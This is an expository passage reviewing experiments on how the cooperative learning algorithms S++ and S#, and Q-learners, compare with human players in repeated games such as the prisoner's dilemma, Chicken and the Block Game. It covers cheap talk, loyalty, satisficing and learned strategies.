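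These ranks depend on the mix of opponents the researchers chose. All of the opponents were programs, so although the ranks show that S++ can deal with many kinds of partner, they don't show that it can do so with people.

### First studies with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 58 people at a university, nearly all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and paid them between $5 and $15 according to their payoffs. Participants played four games, each for 50 to 57 rounds, without knowing how long a game would last. They saw the full payoff table, and after each round they learned what their partner had done and what both had earned. They didn't know whether the partner was a person, S++, a reinforcement learner or a program similar to tit-for-tat.

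Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The third, Shapley's game, is a variant of rock, paper, scissors. When it is played for a single round, its only equilibrium is random play, which earns each player a third of a point on average, but players who take turns winning average half a point each. The researchers designed the fourth game, Chaos, so that the right action would not be obvious.

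S++ earned more with a copy of itself than people earned with each other in every game except Chicken. In Chicken, both copies began by claiming the larger share and sometimes hadn't reached mutual restraint after 50 rounds. Payoffs between copies of S++ rose over time in all four games, while those between people didn't rise consistently.

When the partner was S++, S++ earned more than people did in all four games. But when S++ played with people, it earned only about as much as people earned with each other. The reinforcement learner did worse overall than both S++ and people.

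The article by Crandall and colleagues reports an initial study with the same two algorithms and four games of at least 50 rounds. When a person played with S++, the two reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30% of rounds. The article's preprint, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), adds that people cooperated with S++ as often as they did with each other.

People cooperated so little that the result is somewhat surprising. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least (1.00 − 0.60)/(1.00 − 0.20) = 0.50, and it becomes risk dominant at 0.60. A game with an expected length of 50 rounds has a continuation probability of 0.98, which is above both thresholds. But the participants had little chance to learn from earlier games, unlike Dal Bó and Fréchette's students, who cooperated more with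 experience where cooperation was risk dominant. The people who played against S++ may therefore have been a weaker benchmark than experienced players.

### Adding cheap talk

Earlier research had shown that people cooperate more in repeated games when they can exchange cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Crandall and colleagues therefore extended S++ to send and respond to messages, and called the new algorithm S#.

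Most learning algorithms are hard to express in such messages because people can't interpret their internal numbers. S++ is easier to express because each of its experts represents an agreement that is fair or favours one side, and its trigger strategies have distinct phases for offering, punishing and forgiving. S# gives every expert a small state machine that links game events to phrases from a fixed list of 19.

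Under a typical trigger strategy, S# opens by proposing a joint plan and warning that it will punish a partner who departs from it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner deviates and profits, S# announces a punishment and expresses pleasure as it lowers the partner's payoff. Afterward, it sends a message of forgiveness and returns to its original proposal. If the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, S# may stop sending messages. Crandall and colleagues explain that people often use silence as a punishment and that a player who honestly reveals its plans is easier to exploit.

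S# also uses the partner's messages to narrow its choice of experts. If the partner proposes a plan, S# chooses among the experts that both fit the plan and meet its aspiration level. If no expert does both, it chooses as S++ would. A proposal of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore unacceptable while the aspiration level is 0.80. Once the level has fallen to 0.60, the proposal lets S# find a suitable expert without trial and error.

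A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting. To limit the damage, S# gives less weight to a partner's proposals the more often that partner has failed to follow them.

### The final study

In the final study, 66 volunteers played against each other and against S# in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, again without knowing who their partner was. In some conditions both players could send messages before each round. People could use only the same list of phrases as S#, and neither player saw the other's message before sending their own.

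The Alternator Game combines cooperation with a dispute over who gets the larger payoff first. In the version described in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), each player has three actions. Under the efficient agreement, one player gets 100 and the other 40, and they swap places each round, so each averages 70. But the player due to get 40 can switch actions and get 70 immediately, which cuts the other player's payoff from 100 to 35. To keep the agreement, each player must therefore accept 40 every second round and trust that they will get 100 in the next.

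The article describes the rates of mutual cooperation across the three games in relative terms.

| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Infrequent | Twice as high |
| A person and S# | Infrequent | Twice as high |
| Two copies of S# | About as high as the other pairs achieved with messages | Much higher than the other pairs |

Without messages, S# is identical to S++, so the left-hand column agrees with the earlier studies. People didn't often cooperate with each other or with the program, while two copies of the program did considerably better. Messages helped pairs that included a person start cooperating sooner. Two copies of S# still did much better than those pairs, and Crandall and colleagues attribute much of the difference to loyalty and keeping promises.

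S# achieved this while sending significantly more threats and expressions of hate than people, who sent more praise. Even so, the researchers found no significant difference in how participants rated S# and human partners on intelligence, clarity of intentions or usefulness of messages, or in how often participants took them to be human. A sample of this size could have missed smaller differences.

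Oudah and colleagues varied what the algorithm says separately from how it plays in a study of another 96 people, each of whom played four games with messages. Half were paired with S# and half with a version of EEE that could also send and respond to messages. Each participant encountered four communication styles. The first followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, such as praising improvement and avoiding criticism. The second belittled the partner, the third stated facts without emotion, and the fourth responded to messages but sent none.

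The researchers measured how well each program did in the games and whether people wanted to play with it again. They concluded that the most successful program quickly learned an effective strategy, followed Carnegie's principles, and made its reasoning understandable. S# therefore did not need its original threatening style to succeed with people.

### The Block Game

The Block Game comes closest to bargaining over a division. Two players share nine numbered blocks and take turns picking until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set loses points. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues describe several possible results. Both players can build modest sets worth 18 points, or one can take all the square blocks and get 40 points while the other gets 10.

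Two players who take turns getting the squares average 25 points each per round, which is the game's Nash bargaining solution. One player must give way first, getting 10 points instead of 18 in that round, a loss of 8, and 40 instead of 18 in the next, a gain of 22. If both keep to the arrangement, giving way first is worthwhile when the continuation probability is at least 8/22, or about 0.36. A player who doubts that the other will give way in turn has reason to prefer the safe 18.

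Either player can also retaliate within a round. If one player takes a block that the other needs to complete the best set, the other can take a block that the first player needs. Both then end up with invalid sets and lose points.

A complete plan for this game would list every pick by both players, but few people would describe a plan that way. S# therefore proposes plans in general terms, such as a "fair" solution or one in which "I get the higher payoff", and leaves the partner to work out the details.

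Without messages, S++ didn't usually establish cooperation with people in games as complex as this one. The researchers then tested an early version of S# that sent messages but didn't respond to its partner's. Cheap talk substantially increased its payoffs with people, as it did for human players. This version didn't use its partner's proposals to select experts, so the improvement must have come from its own messages, the partner's response to them, or both.

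The Block Game still differs from ordinary bargaining over money. The blocks allow only certain divisions, so players can't offer whatever amount they like. Players also reach an agreement by taking blocks, so both can lose points through a misunderstanding before they can correct it.

### Limits of the evidence

Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games. They chose the games to represent different types of conflict and argue that the results are likely to generalise, partly because S++ did well with other programs across all 144 types of game. But S++'s success with programs had not predicted how well it would cooperate with people.

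Players also knew each other's payoffs. S++ uses the partner's payoffs to compute its experts, and in many real negotiations it would have to estimate them. In simulations with 50 randomly generated games, Crandall added errors to the programs' estimates of each other's payoffs. S++ earned only slightly less, but the earnings of Bully and other algorithms that calculate a single agreement in advance fell much more. The simulations included only programs, so it is uncertain how people would respond to a proposal based on a mistaken view of what they want.

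The measure of cooperation is also strict. Crandall and colleagues count a round as mutual cooperation only if the players' actions fit the Nash bargaining solution. In Chicken, a pair who take turns claiming the larger share therefore don't count as cooperating, and fall into the same category as a pair who both keep claiming it and get nothing. In the final study, the measure correlated closely with payoffs (0.91), so it was a good guide to how much players earned. It is less reliable for distinguishing pairs who failed to agree from pairs who settled on an agreement that was worse for both than the best one available.

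## Whether loyalty explains the algorithm's advantage over people

When they could exchange messages, two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently than two people did. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to many participants deviating after their pair had begun to cooperate, and many breaking plans they had proposed themselves. S# rarely did either. If they are right, people fall behind mainly because they don't maintain cooperation they have already established.

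### Starting and staying

The researchers treated a pair as having established cooperation once it cooperated in two consecutive rounds. They measured how many rounds pairs took to establish cooperation and what share of those that did never deviated afterward. Both measures combine results from Chicken, the Alternator Game and the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of algorithms played 50 trials of each game, while each type of pair that included a person had 36 pairings in total.

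The article plots both measures but doesn't print the percentages. According to its text, S# did not typically deviate after successive rounds of mutual cooperation, whereas many people did. S# also had a better combined record of starting and maintaining cooperation than other methods of choosing among the same experts. EEE, one of those methods, occasionally switches at random, which can interrupt an arrangement that is working well.

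The human figures are imprecise. With 36 pairs, a share near one half has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and the second measure excludes pairs that never established cooperation. The 66 volunteers filled 72 places in the human pairs, so some people appear more than once.

The second measure also penalizes pairs that start cooperating early, because they have more rounds in which to deviate. If each player deviates at the average human rate of 3.4% per round, a pair has a 50% chance of lasting ten rounds but only about a 4% chance of lasting 45. If copies of S# started sooner than people, the raw shares understate their loyalty relative to people's.

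Chance can make people look less loyal than they are. Two players who choose at random in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, and on average they take 20 rounds to do so twice in a row. Some pairs that later looked disloyal may therefore have cooperated only by chance, without ever having an understanding to break.

### If people had been loyal and honest

Crandall and colleagues then estimated how often human pairs would have cooperated if every player had stayed loyal and kept every stated plan. Their estimate was close to the cooperation rate for two copies of S#. In the preprint, they wrote that human pairs "would have" done nearly as well. In the published article, they changed this to "could have" and added the condition that all other behavior stays the same.

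Crandall told BYU News, in *Let's make a deal*, that about half of the participants lied at some point. In an interview with the online magazine Inverse, he described lying as participants not following through on their own proposals. This definition is broad enough to cover both a player who set out to deceive and one who changed their mind once in a long game.

Loyalty matters only after a pair has established cooperation, while honesty, or keeping promises, can also help a pair start cooperating. If human pairs who were both loyal and honest would nearly match S#, then slow starts for reasons other than broken promises explain little of the gap between people and the algorithm.

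The estimate depends heavily on holding everything else fixed. Suppose two people cooperate from round 9 to round 15 of a 50-round game, one defects in round 16, and they never cooperate again. They cooperate in 7 rounds, or 14%. If both had been loyal, they would have cooperated in 42 rounds, or 84%. If the defection still happened but the pair resumed cooperating after two rounds of punishment, as S# would offer to do, they would have cooperated in 39 rounds, or 78%. Most of the loss in this example comes from the failure to repair the relationship, but the estimate would attribute all of it to disloyalty.

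Other behavior would probably change too. People who had to keep every promise might make fewer, so the estimate may be too high. But people who knew their partner would be loyal might start cooperating sooner, which would make the estimate too low.

The researchers also imposed loyalty on the data after the fact rather than assigning it at random. The people who established cooperation may have been more trusting or more patient than those who didn't. If so, their loyalty is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved after establishing cooperation.

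Pairs of a person and S# cooperated about as often as pairs of people, both with and without messages. This result partly tests whether loyalty explains the algorithm's advantage. If a deviation by either player tends to end cooperation, replacing one of two people with S# should remove about half of the breakdowns, so mixed pairs should cooperate more often than human pairs but less often than pairs of S#. The expected increase may be missing because one disloyal player is enough to cause most of the lost cooperation, or because the demands that S# makes early in a game offset the benefit of its loyalty later. A direct test would randomly assign people to programs that differ only in whether they ever deviate first.

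### Why S# stays

S# keeps its current expert as long as its recent payoff reaches its aspiration level. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, which analyses the earlier algorithm S, calls this satisficing, in the economist Herbert Simon's sense. The agent looks for a suitable payoff target and a behavior that sustains it, even if that behavior is not a best response.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) showed that a rule of this kind can produce lasting cooperation by itself. In their model, each of two players repeats an action as long as its payoff meets or exceeds the player's aspiration. Otherwise the player may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs, apart from occasional random shifts. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and the shifts are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

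Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma that Crandall used have grown used to 0.60 each, and one randomly switches to defecting. The defector gets 1.00, but the other player gets nothing and soon defects as well. Both now earn 0.20, far less than they are used to, so they keep switching until they return to cooperation, the only outcome that gives both of them 0.60. Mutual defection is less stable, because players who are used to 0.20 may happen to cooperate at the same time, and neither then has a reason to switch. Players' aspirations, the payoffs they are used to, must adjust slowly so that they don't fall to 0.20 before cooperation resumes.

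Neither player weighs the immediate gain from defecting against later losses, or needs to know what game they are playing. Crandall and Goodrich note in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* that a satisficing algorithm can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself without letting selfish agents exploit it. A player that keeps getting nothing is dissatisfied and changes its behavior.

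S++ starts with a high aspiration level, which has an effect similar to that of the random shifts. During a long period of mutual defection, this level falls toward 0.20 but stays slightly above it, so S++ always has some chance of trying another expert.

The loyalty of S# is only partly learned, although Crandall and colleagues describe it as learned. During a game, S# learns which agreement its partner will accept, but its designers wrote the rule that makes it stay with that agreement.

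### Bullying and exploitation

The same rule will preserve an unfair arrangement if the payoff is high enough. Crandall and colleagues ran S++ against several partners in Chicken, with 50 trials per partner. Against a copy of itself, S++ first tried to bully its partner into accepting the smaller share, and moved to fair experts when that failed. Against Bully, which does not give way, S++ learned to accept the smaller share. Against one reinforcement learner, it soon settled on experts that claimed the larger share and earned more than its partner.

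Unlike S++, algorithm S did not learn to bully the same reinforcement learner consistently. S++ has a high aspiration level early on, so it can choose only among demanding experts. The learner therefore keeps facing similar demands and learns that giving in yields a higher payoff than resisting.

These results are relevant to the four tests for why an agent cooperates. S++ takes advantage of partners that don't punish, so it has not simply failed to learn that defection can be beneficial.

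When the partner deviates, S++'s response depends on which expert it is following. Its trigger strategies keep a running total of what the partner has gained, which Crandall calls "guilt". They add 0.10 to this total so that the punishment doesn't end when the partner only breaks even. As a result, punishment in the prisoner's dilemma lasts two rounds if the partner keeps defecting. A partner who cooperates in the first of these rounds gets nothing in that round, which ends the punishment early. This partner loses 0.20 overall, while one who keeps defecting loses 0.40.

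However, five of the experts never punish. If both copies of S++ are following such experts, either could gain by defecting until the other became dissatisfied and switched experts. The record of cooperation would not show how weak the deterrent was, because these experts make exactly the same moves as the corresponding trigger strategies while both players cooperate.

S++ should respond to changes in the payoffs but not to changes in the continuation probability. It computes its experts from the payoff table, so it would respond if mutual cooperation paid 0.45 instead of 0.60, which would make taking turns defecting, at an average of 0.50 each, the better equal agreement. But it works with average payoffs, and in the original version Crandall fixed the discount factor of one of its learning experts at 0.95. Two copies that had settled on cooperation would therefore keep cooperating even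 if the true continuation probability were 0.30, where a player who responded correctly to incentives would defect because cooperation can be an equilibrium only at 0.50 or above.

The remaining test, allowing a trained agent to resume learning, hardly applies to an algorithm that learns throughout the game.

### Satisficing, commitment and honesty

Satisficing does not fit the definition of commitment well. S# has not removed its option to defect or attached a penalty to using it, and it may leave an agreement as soon as the payoff is no longer good enough. It also does not have to resist temptation, because it does not check whether defecting would yield a higher payoff unless the override gives control to its reinforcement learner. S# is like someone who stops looking for work after finding a job that pays enough, and who may stay for years without being bound to it.

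While S# is satisfied, its behavior is closer to an inability to defect, but this lasts only as long as its partner keeps cooperating. "Conditional persistence" would be a more accurate name for this than "commitment."

S#'s honesty has a different origin, because its messages are derived from the plan it is set to follow, and Crandall told BYU News that its designers programmed it not to lie. S# therefore largely lacks the option of breaking a promise for profit, although it can still defect. Its messages don't bind it, because they describe the current expert's plan, which changes if S# later switches to another expert.

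Accurate messages still help S#, because a threat deters only a partner who knows about it. Without messages, a partner has to defect to discover that S++ punishes defection, and both players lose points. S# announces the punishment in advance. The partner can't verify the announcement, but may come to believe it after seeing S# carry out its other plans. Honesty also helps two copies of S# coordinate, because false proposals would lead them to follow incompatible plans.

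### Why people deviated

According to Crandall and colleagues, people's deviations almost always lowered their own payoffs, so the deviations are hard to explain as successful exploitation. But they weren't necessarily mistakes at the time. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, explains that human choices in this game are hard to call mistaken because people have different beliefs about their partners' strategies, different attitudes to risk, social preferences and cognitive limits. Robot opponents help to exclude some of these complications, but all of them remain in the S# studies, where participants didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program.

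Simple temptation is a weak explanation for the defections. Against a trigger strategy, defecting gains 0.40 now and loses 0.40 in each of the next two rounds, so it appeals only to a player who values each round at less than about 0.62 times the one before. Ordinary impatience is very unlikely to be that strong when the rounds are so close together. A player who believed the game was about to end might give later rounds that little weight, but defecting in the actual last round would have raised that player's payoff. Such defections must have been rare if nearly all deviations lost points.

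Curiosity fits the evidence better. A player in a cooperating pair doesn't know how the partner would respond to a defection. With 40 rounds left, defecting in every round gains 16 points if the partner never punishes. If the partner punishes as S# does and then forgives, one defection loses 0.40 points. Testing the partner therefore gains points on average if the chance that the partner never punishes is more than 1 in 41, so a player can have good reason to try it even though nearly every test loses points. If a partner who punishes would never forgive, that chance would have to be almost one half, so curiosity is reasonable only for players who expect forgiveness.

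A wish to get ahead would also explain deviations that lower the deviator's own payoff. A player who defects against S# and keeps defecting during the punishment earns 0.40 less than by cooperating, but finishes those three rounds one point ahead of S#. There is little evidence that people care about getting ahead in this way. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) include "competitive" players in their model of turn-taking, alongside cooperative and self-seeking ones, but only as an assumption for forming hypotheses. In their experiments, turn-taking emerged in every treatment, with and without messages.

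People also make errors. Crandall and colleagues did not add any to their games, but participants could still press the wrong button or lose track of whose turn it was in the Alternator Game. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied errors by having participants choose an action that the experiment sometimes failed to carry out. Earlier work had found that such noise reduces cooperation when players can't see each other's intentions, partly because they punish accidental defections. Arechar and colleagues found that cheap talk increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high, but at first decreased it when they were low. An apology or explanation may therefore prevent one slip from ending a profitable relationship, provided both players already have good reason to continue.

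The timing of deviations could help show whether players deviate out of curiosity, by mistake or to get ahead. A curious player should deviate soon after cooperation begins and stop after being punished. Mistakes should occur throughout the game, and a player who makes one should try to return to cooperation at once. A player who wants to get ahead should deviate again after the partner forgives. Curiosity and mistakes seem the most likely causes for the volunteers in the S# studies, who had little experience with these games. Both should become less common with practice, and Romero and Rosokha found that people's strategies became less random with experience. S# may therefore have a smaller advantage over experienced players than over these volunteers.

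## Q-learning and people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike S#, which begins every game with ready-made strategies, several of which already cooperate, a Q-learning program begins with no strategy and has to learn from its payoffs whether cooperation is worthwhile. Kasberger and colleagues trained Q-learning programs in Dal Bó and Fréchette's prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people playing the same game. A lone defector gets 50 points and the betrayed cooperator gets 12, while each player gets 25 for mutual defection and R for mutual cooperation. People cooperated more than programs on their standard settings in every version of the game.

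### The Q-learning rule

A Q-learner stores its payoff estimates in a table. If it remembers only the last round, the table has eight entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the four states, which are the possible outcomes of that round. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and then always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

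After each round, the learner revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (payoff + δ × highest entry in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, not the aspiration level of S++. It sets how much weight the latest round gets. Kasberger and colleagues mostly set it to 0.15.

Suppose δ = 0.90, R = 40 and every entry is 60, which is roughly where the researchers started them. If both players defect, the learner's entry for defecting becomes

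0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (25 + 0.90 × 60) = 62.85.

If both had cooperated, the entry for cooperating would have risen to 65.1 instead. With enough repetition, the entries approach the long-run values of the behavior they represent, which are 25/(1 − 0.90) = 250 for endless mutual defection and 400 for endless mutual cooperation.

The learner updates an entry only when it takes the corresponding action, so it has to explore. In round t it picks an action at random with probability e^(−βt); otherwise it takes the action with the higher entry. With the standard value of β, the chance of a random choice starts near 100%, falls to 50% after about 1,300 rounds and reaches 1% after about 8,800. At that pace, the learner would visit each entry about 20 times through random choices alone. In a second setting, labeled ν = 1,000, exploration fades about fifty times more slowly, and the learner visits each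 entry about 1,000 times through random choices.

Each entry in the learner's Q-table reflects how the partner behaved when the learner last tried the corresponding action. Because the partner is also learning, its behavior may have changed since then.

### Design

Kasberger and colleagues set R to 32, 40 or 48 and δ to 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95, which gives twelve versions of the game. They simulated each version 1,000 times, with a new pair of learners each time. Each pair trained until neither learner's preferred action had changed in any state for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then stopped the updates and the exploration, and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

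Earlier laboratory experiments supplied human data for eight of the twelve versions. For the other four, which combine R of 40 or 48 with δ of 0.90 or 0.95, the researchers recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each participant played up to 15 repeated games, with a partner drawn at random from a group of ten for each game.

For people, δ was the chance that the game would continue after each round, so the average game lasted between 2 and 20 rounds, depending on δ. Each pair of learners instead played one unbroken game from the start of training to the end of the test, so δ was only a number in their update rule.

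### Cooperation rates

| δ | R | People | Algorithms, standard exploration | Algorithms, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
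| 0.95 | 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learning algorithms with standard exploration in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk dominant. People cooperated in about 60% of choices there, while the algorithms almost never did.

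Some large gaps between people and the algorithms are not statistically significant. For example, people cooperated twice as often as the algorithms at δ = 0.90 and R = 40. The algorithms' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 45 points, close to the highest possible for an average of 39%, so most pairs must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever. The significance test compares ranks, and a human group that cooperated 80% of the time ranks above every pair that never cooperated but below every pair that always did. That version of the game also had only six human groups, which made a difference harder to detect.

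When exploration faded more slowly, the algorithms cooperated more where R and δ were both very high and less nearly everywhere else. At δ = 0.95, they overtook people by 2 points for R = 40 and by 4 points for R = 48. Both leads are small but highly significant, probably because pairs of algorithms that cooperate in every round rank above almost any human group.

These small leads depend on which human games the algorithms are compared with. The human averages include participants' first games, whereas the algorithms had finished learning. In the last game of each session, people cooperated 93% of the time at δ = 0.95 for both values of R, more often than those algorithms. Algorithms that explored heavily and remembered two rounds cooperated even more, about 97% of the time for R = 40 and close to 100% for R = 48. But at δ = 0.90 and R = 40, they cooperated only 17% of the time, compared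 with 86% for people in their last game.

Kasberger and colleagues tested Q-learning algorithms with 75 combinations of memory, learning rate and exploration. Averaged over the twelve versions of the game, people cooperated more than the algorithms under every combination, by 20 to 50 points.

Q-learners and people respond to the same incentives. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Q-learners with the human data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected and found correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates. Q-learners tend to cooperate more in the games where people do. A high correlation does not imply similar levels of cooperation, however, and Q-learners seem to need considerably stronger incentives before they cooperate at all.

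Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people have an advantage over Q-learners because they have been learning to cooperate all their lives and can interpret what a partner is trying to do. A Q-learner starts with no experience and initially faces a partner that chooses at random, and defection always yields a higher payoff against random play.

### Different strategies

Each algorithm remembers only one round, so its strategy can be read directly from its Q-table. For people, the researchers estimated the mix of strategies most likely to have produced their choices. The table below groups similar strategies for people, so tit-for-tat includes versions that tolerate one or two defections before responding.

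| Strategy | People, δ = 0.90, R = 40 | Algorithms, δ = 0.90, R = 40 | People, δ = 0.95, R = 48 | Algorithms, δ = 0.95, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 53% | 7% | 44% | 6% |
| Grim trigger | 30% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 0% | 7% | 0% | 64% |
| Always cooperate | 3% | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| Always defect | 5% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
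| Other | 9% | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Despite the zeros reported for grim trigger, some algorithms did learn its table entries, which call for cooperation only after mutual cooperation. The researchers counted these algorithms as always defecting because they ended training in a state other than mutual cooperation, from which grim trigger defects forever. The strategy fails to support cooperation in a single long game, probably because one exploratory defection ends cooperation, which resumes only if both learners happen to explore cooperation in the same round.

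Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from such accidents within two rounds. It became the most common strategy in the more cooperative versions of the game when the algorithms explored heavily. It did not become common at R = 32, where 92% of the heavily exploring algorithms learned to always defect even at δ = 0.95. At R = 32 its punishment is too mild to make it an equilibrium at any δ, so an algorithm can earn more by deviating from it. Kasberger and colleagues find its failure there notable because they mistakenly consider it an equilibrium.

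### Win-shift, lose-shift

The most common strategy among the algorithms at R = 48 and high δ was win-shift, lose-shift, which researchers had not documented before. A player using it cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two such players alternate between cooperating and defecting together, which gives a cooperation rate of 50%. At R = 48, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 unexpectedly lowered the algorithms' cooperation from 66% to 60%, because the share using win-shift, lose-shift rose from 56% to 64%.

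The strategy is never an equilibrium when both players use it. After mutual defection, a player who expects the other to cooperate can defect and get 50 instead of R. Both then defect in the next round, as they would have anyway, and the cycle starts again. The deviating player gains 50 − R every second round and loses nothing.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how learners come to adopt it anyway. Suppose both learners are defecting in every state. Each keeps revising its estimate for defecting after mutual defection, and this estimate may drop below its unchanged estimate for cooperating. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, both get R, which reinforces the switch.

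The cycle lasts only if the learner's estimates fail to rank defecting above cooperating after mutual defection. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, cooperating in that state is worth about 736 points in the long run and defecting about 738. To rank them correctly, the learner needs an accurate estimate for the state in which it alone has defected. The correct value is about 724, but an estimate left over from a period of constant mutual defection would be nearer 500, and the learner seldom reaches that state once exploration has faded.

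An error of (50 − R)/δ in that one entry is enough to hide the gain. The error needed is only 2.1 points at R = 48, where the estimate is 724, but 10.5 points at R = 40 and 18.9 at R = 32. Win-shift, lose-shift was indeed far more common at R = 48 than at the lower values.

Win-shift, lose-shift may also be a stage on the way to the more cooperative win-stay, lose-shift. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses a Q-learner playing a copy of itself and traces a path from always defect to win-shift, lose-shift and then to win-stay, lose-shift. The last step changes only the response to mutual cooperation, from defection to cooperation. If exploration fades too early, learners could stop at win-shift, lose-shift. The results of Kasberger and colleagues fit this account, because more exploration made win-stay, lose-shift more common and win-shift,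 lose-shift less common.

### New partners

People in the laboratory change partners after every game, but the algorithms trained with one partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues therefore tried two arrangements closer to the laboratory setup. In both, a game ended after each round with probability 1 − δ, and the learners had a separate table entry for the first round of a game.

Cooperation rates were similar when the same two learners started each new game together, and the same two shifting strategies sustained most of the cooperation.

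When ten learners changed partners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. This may be because win-shift, lose-shift depends on two learners happening to switch together, which is much less likely to work when they soon change partners. Grim trigger also suffers less from accidental defections, because they don't carry over to the next game. The researchers caution that groups of ten took longer to train, which may explain some of the difference.

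The change brought the algorithms' choice of strategy closer to people's but widened the gap in cooperation rates. It also makes the original comparison look conservative, because the algorithms did best with stable partners, which people in the laboratory never had.

### Why persistence is not enough

The algorithms' policies were frozen during the test, so each algorithm followed the same policy for all 1,000 rounds. People could lose patience, get curious or change their minds, and they still cooperated more, so persistence alone does not produce cooperation.

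Comparing the algorithms with one another also shows that persistence can't explain the differences in cooperation. All of them were equally persistent, yet their average cooperation ranged from 0% to 91% depending on the payoffs, δ and how much they had explored. The pairs differed in the policy they had when the updates stopped, and freezing preserved that policy whether it was good or bad. At δ = 0.90 and R = 40, 43% of the algorithms persisted in always defecting.

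Persistence is also different from loyalty. Two algorithms that follow win-shift, lose-shift never change strategy, but they abandon mutual cooperation every time they reach it. People are much more likely to keep cooperating after both players have cooperated.

The main concern in the S# studies was cooperation breaking down, but most Q-learners in the harder versions of this game never learned to start cooperating, so loyalty would not have helped them. Loyalty probably helped the pairs that learned win-stay, lose-shift, which could cooperate for all 1,000 rounds.

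None of this shows that persistence is useless. A direct test would take algorithms that had learned to cooperate and compare frozen copies with copies that keep learning. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, come close to testing the copies that keep learning. Their learners never stop exploring or updating, so they keep moving from one strategy to another. Under some conditions, they spend most of their time in cooperative strategies.

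Meylahn and Schäfer explain a strategy's persistence by how easily chance can dislodge it. A learner changes its behavior when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which is less likely when the estimates are far apart. They calculated the relevant distances for always defect and for win-stay, lose-shift, and predicted that learners would spend more time in whichever was harder to dislodge. The prediction matched their simulations well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cooperation can thus last in this setting without frozen policies, because the payoffs and the learning process sustain it.

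### People playing against trained algorithms

*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,847 participants that paired people directly with algorithms, which Kasberger and colleagues did not do. If both players cooperated, each got 90 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the cooperator got nothing. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability δ is at least 0.375, and it is risk dominant from 0.583. The researchers used continuation probabilities of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.85, so cooperation was risk dominant only at 0.85.

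Participants played ten games against one of three kinds of opponent, and they knew which kind it was. Some played other people. Others played an imitator, which picked a person from the human sessions at random for each game and copied what that person had done in the same circumstances. The rest played an optimizer, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning that had trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible. The optimizer based its choices on what both players had done in the first round and the previous round.

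The optimizer learned never to cooperate in the first round when δ was 0.40 or 0.55, and always to cooperate when δ was 0.85. It was given no information about risk dominance, and it trained against an imitator of human players, who were far less consistent.

That opening at δ = 0.85 contrasts with the behaviour of Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners. As a fraction of the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 0.60 in this game and 0.67 in theirs with R = 40, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is 0.80 in this game and 0.87 in theirs. The payoffs are nearly the same, yet their learners cooperated 0.35% of the time at δ = 0.75 and 39% at δ = 0.90. The programs differ in several ways, but the training partner is a likely cause. The optimizer trained against the recorded choices of people, many of whom already cooperated,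 whereas the Q-learners trained against other learners that also started untrained.

The table shows how often participants cooperated in the first round, leaving out their first three games.

| Opponent | δ = 0.40 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
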